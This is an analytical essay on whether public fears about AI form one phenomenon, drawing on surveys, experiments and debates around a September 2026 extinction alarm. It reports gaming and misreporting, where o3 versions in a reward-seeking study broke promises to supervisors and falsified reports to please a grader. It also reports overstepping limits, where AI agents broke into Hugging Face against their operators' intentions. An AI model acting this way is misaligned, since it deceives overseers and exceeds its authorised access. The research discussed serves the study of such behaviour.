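Hammer's label fits only in part. The alarm rose within days, and Coxon accused the companies of acting irresponsibly, which is a moral charge as well as a prediction. But people feared death, not the decay of a society's values, and no folk devil emerged. Coxon blamed two companies, and Marks blamed commercial pressure and the fear of less responsible competitors. Greg Landsman, a Democratic congressman, blamed Speaker Johnson for failing to regulate an industry that wanted regulation. A science teacher in Utah told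 the Associated Press that she blamed Trump. Ungar expected blame to circulate like this in a risk society. Above all, the label implies that the fear was exaggerated, which nobody has shown.

The comparison with Covid is less dismissive than it may sound, because Covid killed millions of people. Critics of lockdowns mostly argued that governments had responded badly to a real disease. Someone could likewise think that AI is dangerous but that banning superintelligence would be a mistake. The comparison fails on evidence, though, because there are no comparable figures for extinction by AI. Officials who closed schools in March 2020 could look at hospital admissions and deaths in northern Italy and revise their decisions as the figures changed.

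Ball's charge concerns who raised the alarm. The industry's leaders had talked about extinction since at least 2023, and saying that a product might overpower humanity implies that it is powerful, which could attract investors. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion. But Coxon gave up shares and attacked both his former employers, and Hubinger told the public, including prospective investors, that Anthropic had no plan for its most important problem. Ball's charge is a plausible account of how the idea spread over several years, but it explains that particular week badly. It also leaves open whether the warnings are true, because a company can profit from an accurate warning.

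Futrelle is right about the narrower claim that AI agents can act against their operators' intentions. The attack on Hugging Face had already shown this, and Coxon's post did not make it more certain. But people could accept that claim and still doubt that such agents would ever kill everyone.

Some of what Coxon and Hubinger said can be checked. An anonymous survey could establish how many employees share their fear, and outside experts could ask Anthropic to show them its plan for aligning a superintelligent system. Hubinger's 10% estimate can't be checked this way, so it remains unknown whether the alarm was proportionate.

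### Why a lasting worry has sudden peaks

Specialists had worried about losing control of AI for more than a decade, but most people think about such a subject only when something draws their attention to it. In September several things did so at once. Coxon was a named person who had made a sacrifice, Hubinger gave a number short enough for a headline, and candidates were about to campaign for an election. Politico then commissioned a poll because extinction was in the news, and the result prompted another round of stories within days.

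Similarly, alarm about nuclear power rose sharply after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in March 1979. Reactors elsewhere were no more dangerous than they had been the week before, but people had learned something about them, so it was reasonable for some of them to worry more. But how much attention rises after an event depends on how frightening it is and what else is in the news, as well as on what people learn from it about the danger.

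For this reason the size of the September peak is weak evidence about AI. The new information Coxon and his colleagues provided matters more, and there was fairly little of it. Outsiders already knew that many AI researchers feared extinction, and researchers who fear it will sometimes resign over it whether or not they are right.

Suppose a reader had put the chance that AI would cause extinction at 5%, and thought such a resignation was one and a half times as likely if it would as if it would not. The resignation should then have raised the reader's estimate to about 7%. The 100 million views should not have raised it further, because they were all views of the same post. If everyone had stopped talking about the resignation by November, that would have been no reason to lower the estimate.

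## Whether these fears are one phenomenon or several

The extinction alarm of September 2026 and the lawsuits over companion chatbots were both about AI and involved some of the same companies. OpenAI, whose agents broke into Hugging Face, also makes the chatbot that students use for essays and that some bereaved parents blame for a child's death. But sharing a subject doesn't make these fears one phenomenon. People have worried about cars because of crashes, exhaust fumes and teenagers racing at night, and we would learn nothing about teenage racing by studying exhaust fumes.

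"One phenomenon" could also mean that the same people have all the fears, so that someone alarmed by deepfakes would probably be alarmed by runaway AI too. Researchers can test this by asking the same respondents about both. Or it could mean that the fears rise and fall for the same reasons, so that a frightening story about one would change the others. Testing that requires an experiment or repeated surveys of the same people.

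People can have two fears without an increase in one increasing the other. For example, nervous people may be afraid of both flying and spiders, but news of a plane crash won't make them more afraid of spiders.

### The cases side by side

The answers to the six questions differ a good deal, even among the fears about products already in use.

| Fear | Harm, and to whom | Who gets the blame | Who raises the alarm | Checkable now? | In proportion? | Fades or lasts? |
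|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companion chatbots | Isolation, delusions and suicide, mainly among the young | The companies | Bereaved parents and lawyers, then officials | Single cases largely, the overall rate not yet | Exaggerated for typical users, unknown for people in crisis | Has lasted two years |
| Election deepfakes | Deceived voters and lost trust | Foreign states and AI companies, then the rival party | Experts, officials, journalists and candidates | Use can be counted, effects on votes need experiments | Exaggerated in 2024 | Returns with each election |
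| Sexual deepfakes | Humiliation and blackmail, mostly of women and girls | People who make the images, app makers and X | Victims, parents and child-safety groups | Largely | Broadly yes | Has lasted and grown |
| Cheating with AI | Unfair grades, then lost learning | Students, then universities and AI companies | Teachers and journalists | Learning yes, cheating only roughly | Exaggerated in 2023, unsettled for learning | Bans faded, worry about assessment lasts |
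| Loss of control | AI that nobody can correct, at worst harming everyone | Single firms for incidents, competition for the general danger | Researchers and company heads | Present failures only | Unknown | Has lasted since at least 2014 |
| Extinction alarm of September 2026 | The death of everyone | AI companies, their competitors and politicians | A researcher who resigned, then colleagues | What researchers believe, but not the odds | Unknown | Rose within days, later course unclear |

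According to the sorting claim, the first four rows should look like moral panics and the last two like the worries of a risk society. The claim fits loss of control best, because that worry resembles the hazards Beck described in scale, duration and the way blame circulates. It also fits the first months of alarm about cheating fairly well, when there was a folk devil and people exaggerated the rise in dishonesty.

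The claim fails most clearly for sexual deepfakes, because the alarm roughly matches a harm that researchers can largely count. It doesn't fit companion chatbots well either, because hardly anyone blames the users. It also fits the existential worries poorly, since many of the best-known warnings about loss of control come from company heads rather than the grassroots, and the September alarm rose as suddenly as any moral panic.

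The clearest difference between the two groups is how well people can check the fears against evidence. A school can give students a supervised test, but there is no record of past extinctions to consult. The difference is one of degree, though. METR's investigators could read what the agents wrote while they attacked Hugging Face, whereas nobody has measured how often chatbots seriously harm their users. A fear can also be checkable without being a panic, as sexual deepfakes show.

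### Four distinctions hidden in "near-term" and "long-term"

The labels are part of the difficulty. "Near-term" refers to time and "existential" to the size of the harm, so a scare can be both. A terrorist group that used today's AI to make a pandemic virus would be a near-term problem and possibly an existential one.

Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, found a similar confusion among researchers on the ethics and social effects of AI, who often described themselves as working on either "near-term" or "long-term" issues. They argued that these words bundle together four separate matters:

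- Capabilities: whether the concern is about present AI systems or much more advanced ones.
- Impacts: whether the effects on society come soon or far in the future.
- Certainty: whether people understand the problem fairly well or have to speculate.
- Extremity: whether the concern covers harms of every size or mainly very large ones.

All four are matters of degree, and writers often switch between them without noticing. A career guide that Prunkl and Whittlestone quote defines near-term issues by when they arise and long-term issues by how advanced the AI is. Definitions like these make it easy to overlook a present system whose effects last for generations, such as an algorithm that entrenches inequality.

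The labels also lead people to argue past each other. In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni disputed Bostrom's warnings by citing a survey in which experts did not expect superhuman AI soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell, two other AI researchers, replied that Bostrom's argument did not depend on superhuman AI arriving soon. Etzioni had disputed the timing, but Bostrom was mainly warning about how bad the outcome could be.

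Comparing companion chatbots and loss of control on all four scales shows that they are less opposed than they first appear. Companion chatbots use present capabilities, while the worst loss-of-control scenarios require much more advanced ones. But the agents that broke into Hugging Face already existed in July 2026, so loss of control is no longer only a concern about future systems.

The impacts also overlap in time. A chatbot might contribute to a death within months, and might also change how a generation makes friends over several decades. An AI agent can do damage in a week, while a permanent loss of control would last as long as people existed.

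Certainty varies more within each case than between cases. Logs are good evidence of what a chatbot or an agent wrote, but they aren't enough to determine how many users chatbots harm or whether AI systems could ever overpower humanity.

The two cases differ most clearly in how extreme the harm could be. At worst, companion chatbots could cause a great many deaths, whereas loss of control could kill everyone. Prunkl and Whittlestone suggest that researchers may be divided largely by a tension between certainty and extremity, because people who study the largest harms usually have to accept weaker evidence. Two people could therefore agree on every fact about chatbots and rogue agents and still disagree about which problem should get more funding.

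The harms may also be connected. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the damage AI does to society today could make other existential risks worse. For example, if deepfakes led people to distrust official warnings, a government would find it harder to contain a deadly pandemic. The paper proposes ways this could happen but does not estimate how likely they are. Even if the paper is right, people who worry about deepfakes may never have thought of the connection.

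### Who holds which fears

The best support for treating the fears as one comes from Travis M.'s *What concerns people about AI?*, which surveyed 403 American adults in October 2025. They rated 16 concerns about AI from 0 ("not at all concerned") to 4 ("extremely concerned"). The list included misinformation and deepfakes, secret use of AI for schoolwork, relationships with AI, handing over control to AI, and superintelligence. People who were more worried about any one of these tended to be more worried about each of the others, and the average correlation was 0.48.

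A factor analysis, which looks for a few hidden variables that could explain why answers go together, found that a single factor accounted for about half of the variation in the answers. This method can show that people who have one worry tend to have another, but not why they do or whether the harms themselves are related. The result also adds little to the correlations, because an average correlation of 0.48 among 16 questions already implies a common factor of about that size.

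A correlation of 0.48 is substantial for a survey, but it means that people's ratings of one concern account, on average, for only about 23% of the variation in their ratings of another. Some of the correlation may also come from the way people fill in surveys. Respondents rated all 16 concerns on the same scale, so anyone who habitually chooses high numbers would seem worried about all of them.

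Another survey suggests that part of the link has nothing to do with AI. In *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception*, Rafe, Baitullah and Das (2026) sorted 5,255 Americans into four groups by their answers to nine questions about AI. The most worried group, "Extreme Alarm", made up 29%. The more worried a group was about AI, the worse it rated local driving hazards, such as speeding and drivers distracted by phones.

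Rafe and colleagues think this pattern reflects people's underlying worldviews, but a general tendency to worry or to choose high ratings could also produce it. The exception was a question comparing AI drivers with human ones, where answers depended on how much people trusted AI rather than how worried they were about it.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran a different factor analysis and found that people's answers about existential and immediate risks formed separate factors. This seems to contradict the idea of a single fear, but both results can be right because separate factors can be correlated. Pupils who are good at maths, for example, tend to be good at languages too, but a researcher who looks more closely can still distinguish the two abilities.

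People's rankings of the concerns also don't follow the division that the sorting claim makes. In Travis M.'s survey, misinformation came first, handing over control seventh, secret use of AI twelfth, superintelligence thirteenth and relationships with AI fifteenth. Many of the gaps in the middle were small enough to be due to chance, but misinformation and relationships with AI ranked far apart even though both concern products already in use.

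Lists like this can suggest fears to people, so it helps to know what they mention without one. For *The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes* (2025), researchers asked 330 Americans to describe their own fears about AI. They recorded 144 mentions of lost jobs, 55 of misinformation, 49 of AI becoming uncontrollable and only 11 of weaker social ties. Misinformation and uncontrollable AI came up about equally often, and job loss came up far more often than either. The fear of job loss doesn't fit neatly into either half of the sorting claim, because it concerns ordinary economic harm, much of it still to come, and doesn't require a folk devil or a rogue machine.

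Experts' worries were just as scattered. Saeri and colleagues asked their panel to choose, from 24 risks, the three that worried them most for the next five years. The most common choice, weapons and cyberattacks, got only 26.8%. Disinformation got 22.1% and dangerous AI capabilities 21.6%.

In a September 2026 Quinnipiac University Poll, 38% of Americans were very concerned that future AI could threaten the survival of humanity and 35% were somewhat concerned, which together make up the 73% in that month's headlines. When asked which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own, despite recent warnings about rogue agents.

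The answer that 52% gave shows whom they expected to cause the harm, but not how large they expected it to be. Someone picturing a scammer with a cloned voice could have given it, and so could someone picturing a government starting a war with AI weapons. It would therefore be a mistake to count the 52% as choosing near-term worries over existential ones.

### Party, age and knowledge

In late 2025, these worries differed little by party. *U.S. public attitudes on artificial intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 2,519 adults that October and found that 49% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans thought AI would be very or extremely risky for society. Political views didn't predict overall concern in Travis M.'s survey either, although conservatives were slightly less worried about inequality and bias.

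The differences were clearer by the following summer. *Artificial Intelligence — Topline Report* (Annenberg Public Policy Center, 2026) gives the share of American adults who expected AI to have a negative effect on various parts of life over the next ten years. The mental health figures are from February and March 2026, and the others are from June and July.

| Expected negative effect on | All adults | Democrats | Republicans | Aged 18 to 29 | Aged 65 and over |
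|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children's safety online | 61% | 66% | 57% | 66% | 57% |
| Jobs | 58% | 66% | 50% | 69% | 50% |
| Accuracy of online news and information | 51% | 57% | 45% | 63% | 43% |
| Mental health | 48% | 52% | 46% | 53% | 41% |
| Education and skills | 40% | 46% | 33% | 51% | 29% |

Democrats were more pessimistic on every question here, by between 6 points (on mental health) and 16 points (on jobs). Half of Republicans still expected harm to jobs, which fits the bipartisan concern described in Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). In September, YouGov found a wider gap of 24 points on the seriousness of AI's risks, but the questions differed, so it is hard to say how fast the parties moved apart.

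If people increasingly take their view of AI from their party, their answers about chatbots, jobs and extinction will become more alike. The fears would then look more like one phenomenon in surveys, even though the harms were no more similar than before.

The age differences are evidence against treating the near-term scares as ordinary moral panics. When a society panics about how a new amusement affects the young, one would expect older people to be the most alarmed. In the Annenberg survey, young adults were the most pessimistic age group about education and jobs, and more pessimistic than people over 65 about mental health. The survey included only 213 people under 30, so their 9-point difference from the oldest group on children's safety could be due to chance, but the 22-point difference on education is too large to be explained that way. Eom and colleagues found a similar pattern,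 with 57% of people aged 18 to 25 and 44% of those over 65 calling AI very or extremely risky for society.

Using AI is less consistently related to worry. In the Annenberg survey, 49% of people who had not used AI in the past month expected it to harm education, compared with 31% of heavy users. The two groups hardly differed on privacy, at 68% and 69%. Using AI may reassure people about education, but people who dislike its effect on education may also avoid using it.

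Travis M.'s survey gives little support to the view that people fear AI because they know little about it. Hilliard, Kazim and Ledain (2024), for example, describe "mass hysteria" about a robot-induced doomsday in *Are the robots taking over?* and consider lack of education about AI one of the main causes. In the survey, how much people said they knew about AI was unrelated to how worried they were. The researchers also gave about half the participants longer descriptions of each concern, with examples. This raised average concern by only 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 4, which could be chance.

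These results don't rule out the ignorance theory, because people are poor judges of their own knowledge and only ten participants called themselves experts. But Hubinger and the 1,386 employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* know a lot about AI, so ignorance can't be the whole explanation.

### Whether the fears move together

Even if the same people hold several fears, the fears may change for separate reasons. Annenberg interviewed the same 1,241 people in early 2026 and again in the summer. The share of Americans who opposed new data centres in their area rose from 49% to 61%, while the share who expected AI to have a negative effect on the country fell from 42% to 39%, a change that could be chance. Opposition to data centres is a different kind of complaint from the cases in the table, but it grew without people becoming more pessimistic about AI in general.

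The fears also differ in how far they move people to act. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people, and those about existential risk had the least in every demographic group. The test took place before the September 2026 alarm, so messages about extinction might do better now. Still, if all the messages had drawn on a single fear of AI, the results would probably have been more alike.

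Distrust of AI companies is one plausible common cause. Quinnipiac found that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in their leaders. A scandal at OpenAI could make people more worried about both chatbots and rogue agents. It would be less likely to affect fears about a cheating classmate or a rival party's deepfakes, because those mostly concern what other people do with AI.

Shared distrust could also lead people with different fears to support the same rules. In the same poll, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development. A parent worried about chatbots and an engineer worried about extinction could both support this, though they might want the standards to cover different things.

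### Three experiments with headlines

Hoes and Gilardi's experiments are the most direct test of whether one fear affects another. Critics often argue that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI does now. If so, reading about extinction should make people less concerned about present harms, whereas it should make them more concerned if they have one general fear of AI.

The researchers recruited 10,800 people through Prolific, an online survey platform, and balanced the samples for ideology and gender. The first experiment, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, that May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. No one took part more than once.

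In each experiment, the researchers randomly assigned people to one of four groups. One group read five headlines with short introductions about AI as an existential threat, another read five about immediate risks such as bias and misinformation, and a third read five about AI's benefits. The control group read none. To keep the style consistent, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines and introductions in the manner of *The New York Times*.

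The participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. Of these three, participants in the first experiment rated only capability, and those in the second did not rate capability. The table shows how existential headlines changed the ratings.

| What people rated | Experiment | Scale | Change in points | Adjusted P-value |
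|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | February | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | under 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | June | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | June | 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate risks | February | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | under 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate risks | June | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
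| AI's capability to cause immediate risks | June | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate risks | May | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood of immediate risks | June | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate risks | May | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact of immediate risks | June | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A P-value is the probability of getting a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect, and researchers usually treat values below 0.05 as evidence of an effect. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, so a few would probably have passed that test by chance. They adjusted the P-values to allow for this.

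Headlines about existential risk from AI raised people's belief in that risk by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale, but did not consistently lower their concern about immediate harms.

Six of the table's seven estimates for immediate risks are increases, but only the one from February is clearly more than chance. That result slightly supports the idea of a general fear of AI, though the larger June experiment did not clearly confirm it.

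The exception is the May result, in which existential headlines lowered the perceived impact of immediate risks by 0.42 points. That is the largest change in the table, and it narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. In June the estimate was a rise of 0.11, and the unadjusted P-value implies a plausible range from a fall of about 0.2 to a rise of about 0.4, which is hard to reconcile with a fall as large as May's. The paper's title is still slightly stronger than its evidence supports. Hoes is more careful in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying only that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" reduce alertness to present ones.

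Regardless of what they had read, people thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that the immediate harms were more likely. Yet they rated the impact of the two kinds of harm similarly. Taken literally, these ratings would mean that people think a catastrophe for humanity matters about as much as biased decisions or lost jobs. They seem more likely to have been expressing general unease than comparing the size of the harms.

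The experiments measured the effect of five headlines in the first half of 2024, and months of frightening news could affect people differently. The September 2026 alarm exposed people to much more such news than the experiments did, but it doesn't seem to have changed how Quinnipiac's respondents expected AI to affect their daily lives.

A participant can also rate both extinction and deepfakes nine out of ten, but a congressional committee with time for one hearing has to choose a subject, and a foundation can't spend the same million dollars on two problems. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that Hoes and Gilardi's results leave open what happens to institutional agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Researchers could investigate this by tracking hearings, grants and enforcement cases for several years and checking whether work on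 present harms shrank when attention to extinction grew.

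## How a verdict on one fear is carried over to another

People often judge one fear about AI by its connection with another. For example, a columnist who remembers foolish alarms about earlier inventions may conclude that extinction is nothing to worry about. A campaigner who takes extinction seriously may decide that a chatbot's flattery must be an early sign of it. Such arguments can be sound, depending on what the fears have in common besides the label "AI". Similarly, a doctor who finds lead in one child's blood has good reason to test the neighbours' children if they drink from the same pipe, but not if they only go to the same dentist.

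### The record of past panics

The best-known version of the dismissive argument is the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen's *Why AI will save the world* (2023). He wrote that every important technology, from electric lights to the Internet, had set off a moral panic, and that the latest panic about AI was not the first. Wladawsky-Berger (2023) quotes Andreessen's view that a moral panic is "by its very nature irrational", since it turns what may be a legitimate concern into hysteria.

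Fortune (2023) reported that Andreessen treated fears for creativity, jobs and humanity as a single "freakout" and compared it with the Salem witch trials and the rise of Nazism. The Nazi example hardly shows that alarm is usually misplaced. Andreessen presumably meant that the Nazis were the hysterical ones, but people who were alarmed by them were right.

Similar arguments appeared during the extinction alarm of September 2026. Kitson (2026), in *Don't panic! It's always been like this!*, listed "grey goo" (runaway nanomachines), "Frankenfoods" (genetically modified crops) and newspapers of the 1940s that called the first electronic computers a monster that might soon take control. The argument has four steps:

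1. New technologies have repeatedly caused public alarm.
2. Most of those alarms turned out to be exaggerated.
3. The fear that AI will cause human extinction is another alarm about a new technology.
4. That fear is therefore probably exaggerated as well.

Insurers reason much like this when they price a policy for a driver they have never met. The method works if the past cases resemble the new one, and can go badly wrong if they don't. Suppose a historian listed 40 past scares about technology. All the figures in this table are invented.

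| Type of scare | Scares | Proved right | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Media and youth | 32 | 2 | about 6% |
| Industrial hazards | 8 | 4 | 50% |
| All together | 40 | 6 | 15% |

Anyone who relied on the pooled rate of 15% would worry too much about the next children's craze and too little about the next suspicious chemical. That rate also depends on which scares the historian happened to list. If the list had 8 media scares and 32 industrial ones, and the rate for each kind stayed the same, the pooled rate would be 41%.

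With only eight industrial scares, the underlying share of alarms that were justified could be anywhere from about 16% to 84%. Even if half of all such alarms were justified, that would not mean the chance of human extinction is 50%, because none of the earlier hazards killed everyone.

A sceptic can fairly reply that nobody has shown that runaway AI belongs with asbestos rather than comic books. Any event belongs to many classes with different success rates, a difficulty philosophers call the reference class problem. People tend to pick the class that suits them. Mueller's *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism* (2026) compares AI with failed predictions of catastrophic war rather than with media scares or industrial hazards. One such prediction came from the political scientist Hans Morgenthau, who said in 1979 that the world was moving "ineluctably" towards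 a nuclear third world war.

None of the predictions on Mueller's list came true. But any list of extinction predictions drawn up by survivors must have a success rate of zero. A run of failures is also weak evidence against modest probabilities. If ten people each correctly gave a separate disaster a 10% chance, there would still be a 35% chance that none of the disasters happened.

Mueller complains, with some justice, that people who now put the chance of extinction within a decade at 10% will be able to say they were 90% right if everyone survives. If a reader started out thinking that Hubinger's 10% and no risk at all were equally likely to be correct, then after ten years without extinction they should still give the 10% estimate a 47% chance of having been right. Survival would therefore be only weak evidence for the sceptics over Hubinger.

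The number of false alarms a study finds depends on how it defines them. For a 2013 report on early warnings, the European Environment Agency looked for cases in which governments had regulated as a precaution and the regulation later proved unnecessary. According to PreventionWeb, the researchers analysed 88 supposed false alarms and found only four clear ones. One objection, published on Cambridge Network, is that the definition kept the number low, because a case counted only if regulators had acted and there was high confidence that the risk was small. Under that definition, a baseless fear that every government ignored could not count as a false alarm.

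Most of the other cases in the agency's reports are warnings that people ignored. Pessimists Archive, the project Andreessen cites for the history of moral panics, collects alarms about technology. Neither collection is a random sample of past warnings, so neither can be used to reliably estimate how often warnings turn out to be right.

Researchers could make the choice of class less arbitrary by deciding in advance which features should matter. One might be whether investigators had already seen the harmful process happen on a small scale. On that test, the attack on Hugging Face would support the fear, while the lack of evidence for lasting aims in AI systems would weigh against it. But this argument relies mostly on evidence about AI, with history only as a starting point.

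Andreessen concedes that many new technologies have led to bad outcomes, and that a panic does not mean there is nothing to worry about. He is right, so the argument from past panics has little force against any particular fear.

### Flattery as early misalignment

Some people carry a verdict in the other direction, from extinction to the near-term scares. The crudest version is that AI might kill everyone, so every complaint about AI deserves the same alarm. This is plainly invalid. An asteroid could kill everyone too, but that is no reason to be terrified of hail. A better version relies on a shared cause:

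1. Training that rewards approval can teach an AI system to pursue approval instead of what its developers intended.
2. This tendency is one of the main reasons to fear losing control of AI.
3. Companion chatbots flatter their users because of the same tendency.
4. Their flattery is therefore early misalignment, and deserves the same concern.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI and the safety laboratory Apollo Research, provides strong evidence that training can have this effect. The paper examines whether models do what they believe is rewarded by their grader, the automated process that scores their work. Such reward-seeking is hard to detect because a reward-seeking model behaves just like an obedient one as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

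The researchers therefore made the two conflict. They trained two copies of the same model, each on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. In one copy's documents, a grader rewarded finishing the task, while OpenAI leaders wanted honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain tool, although it needed the tool to finish its programming task.

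They did this with early and late versions of OpenAI's o3 model from the same training run. The table shows how often each version broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Believed the grader rewarded finishing | Believed the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version's honesty depended far more on what it believed about the grader. The same pattern appeared in a second test, where the model had to falsify reports to succeed.

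The effects are large, but they come from programming tasks and a single training run. OpenAI had also given these versions no safety training, so they were not the o3 that the public used. Højmark and colleagues point out that a model might reason about graders during programming but rely on simpler habits of satisfying users in ordinary chat.

Pleasing a grader can also be quite different from pleasing a user. In further programming tests, the o3 versions often followed the grader's supposed preferences over those of users. The researchers also trained three copies of another model, one each to please graders, users and OpenAI's leaders, and their method correctly identified which was which.

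A companion chatbot that tells a lonely man nobody else understands him is pleasing the user. It may do this because training rewarded such remarks, because it picked them up from human writing, or because the company's instructions tell it to be affectionate. If the company wants the flattery, the chatbot is doing what its developers intended, and "misalignment" is the wrong word, even if the flattery is bad for the man.

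A similar experiment could test the claim of a shared cause. Researchers could use invented documents to train one copy of a companion model to believe that its grader rewards candour while users want flattery, and another to believe the reverse. If the model flattered more when it believed the grader preferred flattery, the claim would be much stronger. If both copies flattered equally, the flattery would seem to have another cause, although Højmark and colleagues warn that a null result might only mean that the documents had not instilled the intended beliefs.

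Even a confirmed shared cause would justify only part of the conclusion. Suppose an engineer discovers that a type of bolt used in both a garden gate and a railway bridge rusts through in five years. Both owners should replace it with a better bolt, but nobody could learn from the gate how many people would die if the bridge collapsed.

When two fears share a cause, what researchers learn about that cause, such as how training produces a tendency and how to detect it, applies to both. The likelihood and size of the harm need to be judged separately for each fear, because they also depend on what a system can do and who is exposed to it. A chatbot that can only send messages, for example, would have difficulty stopping anyone from switching it off. Parents can likewise judge the evidence about harm to users of AI companions without comparing it to extinction.

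Reassurance has the same limits. A company that trains its chatbot not to flatter has not shown that it can control its agents. Højmark and colleagues think that training against bad behaviour may sometimes change only what a model believes the grader rewards in that setting. Models also differ in how far they shift towards the grader's preferences. When another laboratory trained two models in a way that led them to cheat at programming, the average shift rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in one and from 2 to 15 in the other.

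### Extinction talk as marketing

Other critics focus on why people talk about extinction. Messer (2026), in *The death of humanity*, writes that "everyone selling you that story is selling you something." Pitcher (2026), in *AI alarmism is all too human*, suggests that somebody from the industry warns of universal death whenever AI drops out of the news, because scare stories help attract investment. Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, thinks that many of the people who give these warnings believe them, but that alarmism can still become "a kind of salesmanship".

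Luccioni and LaCroix develop the idea into a theory of an inverted moral panic. They argue that the heads, chief scientists and investors of the companies that make the product raise the alarm, rather than the usual moral entrepreneurs, and that the folk devil is an imaginary, almost human machine. The alarm makes the product seem powerful, and it may also help to bring in costly licensing rules, which are harder for small competitors to afford.

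Luccioni and LaCroix add that descriptions of "rogue" agents after the Hugging Face attack made OpenAI's security failures look like a machine's quirks. Ball reports a similar point from the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who said that engineers had accidentally left the agents a route to the Internet. This complaint is persuasive whatever one thinks about the risk of extinction from AI.

Luccioni and LaCroix start from the claim that "AI" has no single meaning. It can refer to a method, a product, an industry or a machine that doesn't exist, so a claim about one system may not be true of another. That is a good reason not to merge fears about AI, but in their wider theory they discuss "the moral panic about AI" as one thing and use exaggerated worries about AI companions as an example of it. By their own reasoning, this example cannot show that the fear of losing control is exaggerated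 too.

*From moral panic to pragmatic governance* also treats the fear of extinction as panic, which it contrasts with a pragmatic search for problems that people can measure and fix. But in its table comparing the two, the panic column includes facial recognition that misidentifies people because of their race, which is a real and measurable problem. The pragmatic column lists remedies for much the same concerns.

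That table therefore mainly separates complaints from solutions, and a fear's place in the panic column isn't evidence that it is exaggerated. A danger that nobody can yet measure would also fail the pragmatic test, however large. Failing that test is a good reason to look for better measurements of extinction risk, but not to dismiss it.

Both papers reverse the sorting claim, treating extinction as the panic and several present harms as the real problem. If people can use the term "moral panic" to sort the same fears in opposite ways, it probably reflects little more than what they already think of the evidence.

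Put into premises, the marketing argument is simple:

1. AI companies gain money or influence when people believe that AI could cause extinction.
2. People who gain from a belief may spread it whether or not it is true.
3. The companies' warnings are therefore weak evidence of the danger.
4. So the danger is not real.

It is reasonable to discount AI companies' warnings, but that doesn't mean the danger is unreal. If a roofer tells every customer that the roof leaks, a customer learns nothing about the roof from hearing it, and the sensible response is to look in the attic. For AI, the equivalent is to seek evidence that doesn't depend on a company's word, such as tests by outside researchers.

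People who dismiss the danger can have motives too. Andreessen's firm invests in AI companies, which could lose money if governments restricted them. This is a good reason to check his account of past panics, just as Sam Altman's interests are a good reason to check his warnings, but neither man's finances determine what an AI system will do.

### Extinction talk as distraction

A related complaint is that talk about extinction draws attention away from the harm AI does now. Ball lists fraud, child abuse images, breaches of artists' copyright and political deepfakes among the neglected problems. He also cites Jack Stilgoe, a science policy expert, who thinks claims about existential threats may obscure such dangers, whether or not anyone intends it.

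Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, collected versions of this complaint from the press and reconstructed it as a formal argument:

1. Talk of existential risk has four effects. It increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they argue for self-regulation, allows companies to frame public discussion around future risks, and leads politicians to write bills about future AI.
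2. If it has these effects, it distracts from the real harm that AI causes today.
3. Talk of existential risk therefore distracts from that harm.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so the only question is whether the premises are true. For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues asked whether it had happened, whether talk of existential risk had caused it, and whether it would distract anyone.

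Investment in generative AI grew almost eightfold from its 2022 level, to $25.2 billion. ChatGPT's success is a simpler explanation for that growth, and it would also have made people more worried. AI executives have a prominent voice in policy debates, but so have executives in many other industries. Those in tobacco and energy generally used it to play down risks.

Swoboda and colleagues found little evidence that companies consistently steer discussion towards the future. Embarrassing failures in current products can hurt a company's brand. In February 2024, for example, Google took a Gemini image feature offline because its pictures were biased and historically inaccurate. Politicians were also still acting on present problems. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content but vetoed one on catastrophic risk.

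They also reject the assumption that attention to one danger always comes at the expense of another, though they accept some trade-offs. For example, removing biased and abusive text from training data may reduce present harm but do little to prevent a catastrophe.

This is a good case that critics have not proved the distraction, but a weaker case that it hasn't happened. Part of the evidence is that AI ethics organisations have kept their funding, but that funding might have grown faster without the distraction. The evidence also predates September 2026, when extinction received far more attention. Hoes and Gilardi's headline experiments are reassuring about the public, but they don't show how institutions spend their time and money.

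One of Swoboda's co-authors, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk. If executives' motives matter, so does this affiliation, and both are reasons to check an argument but not to reject it.

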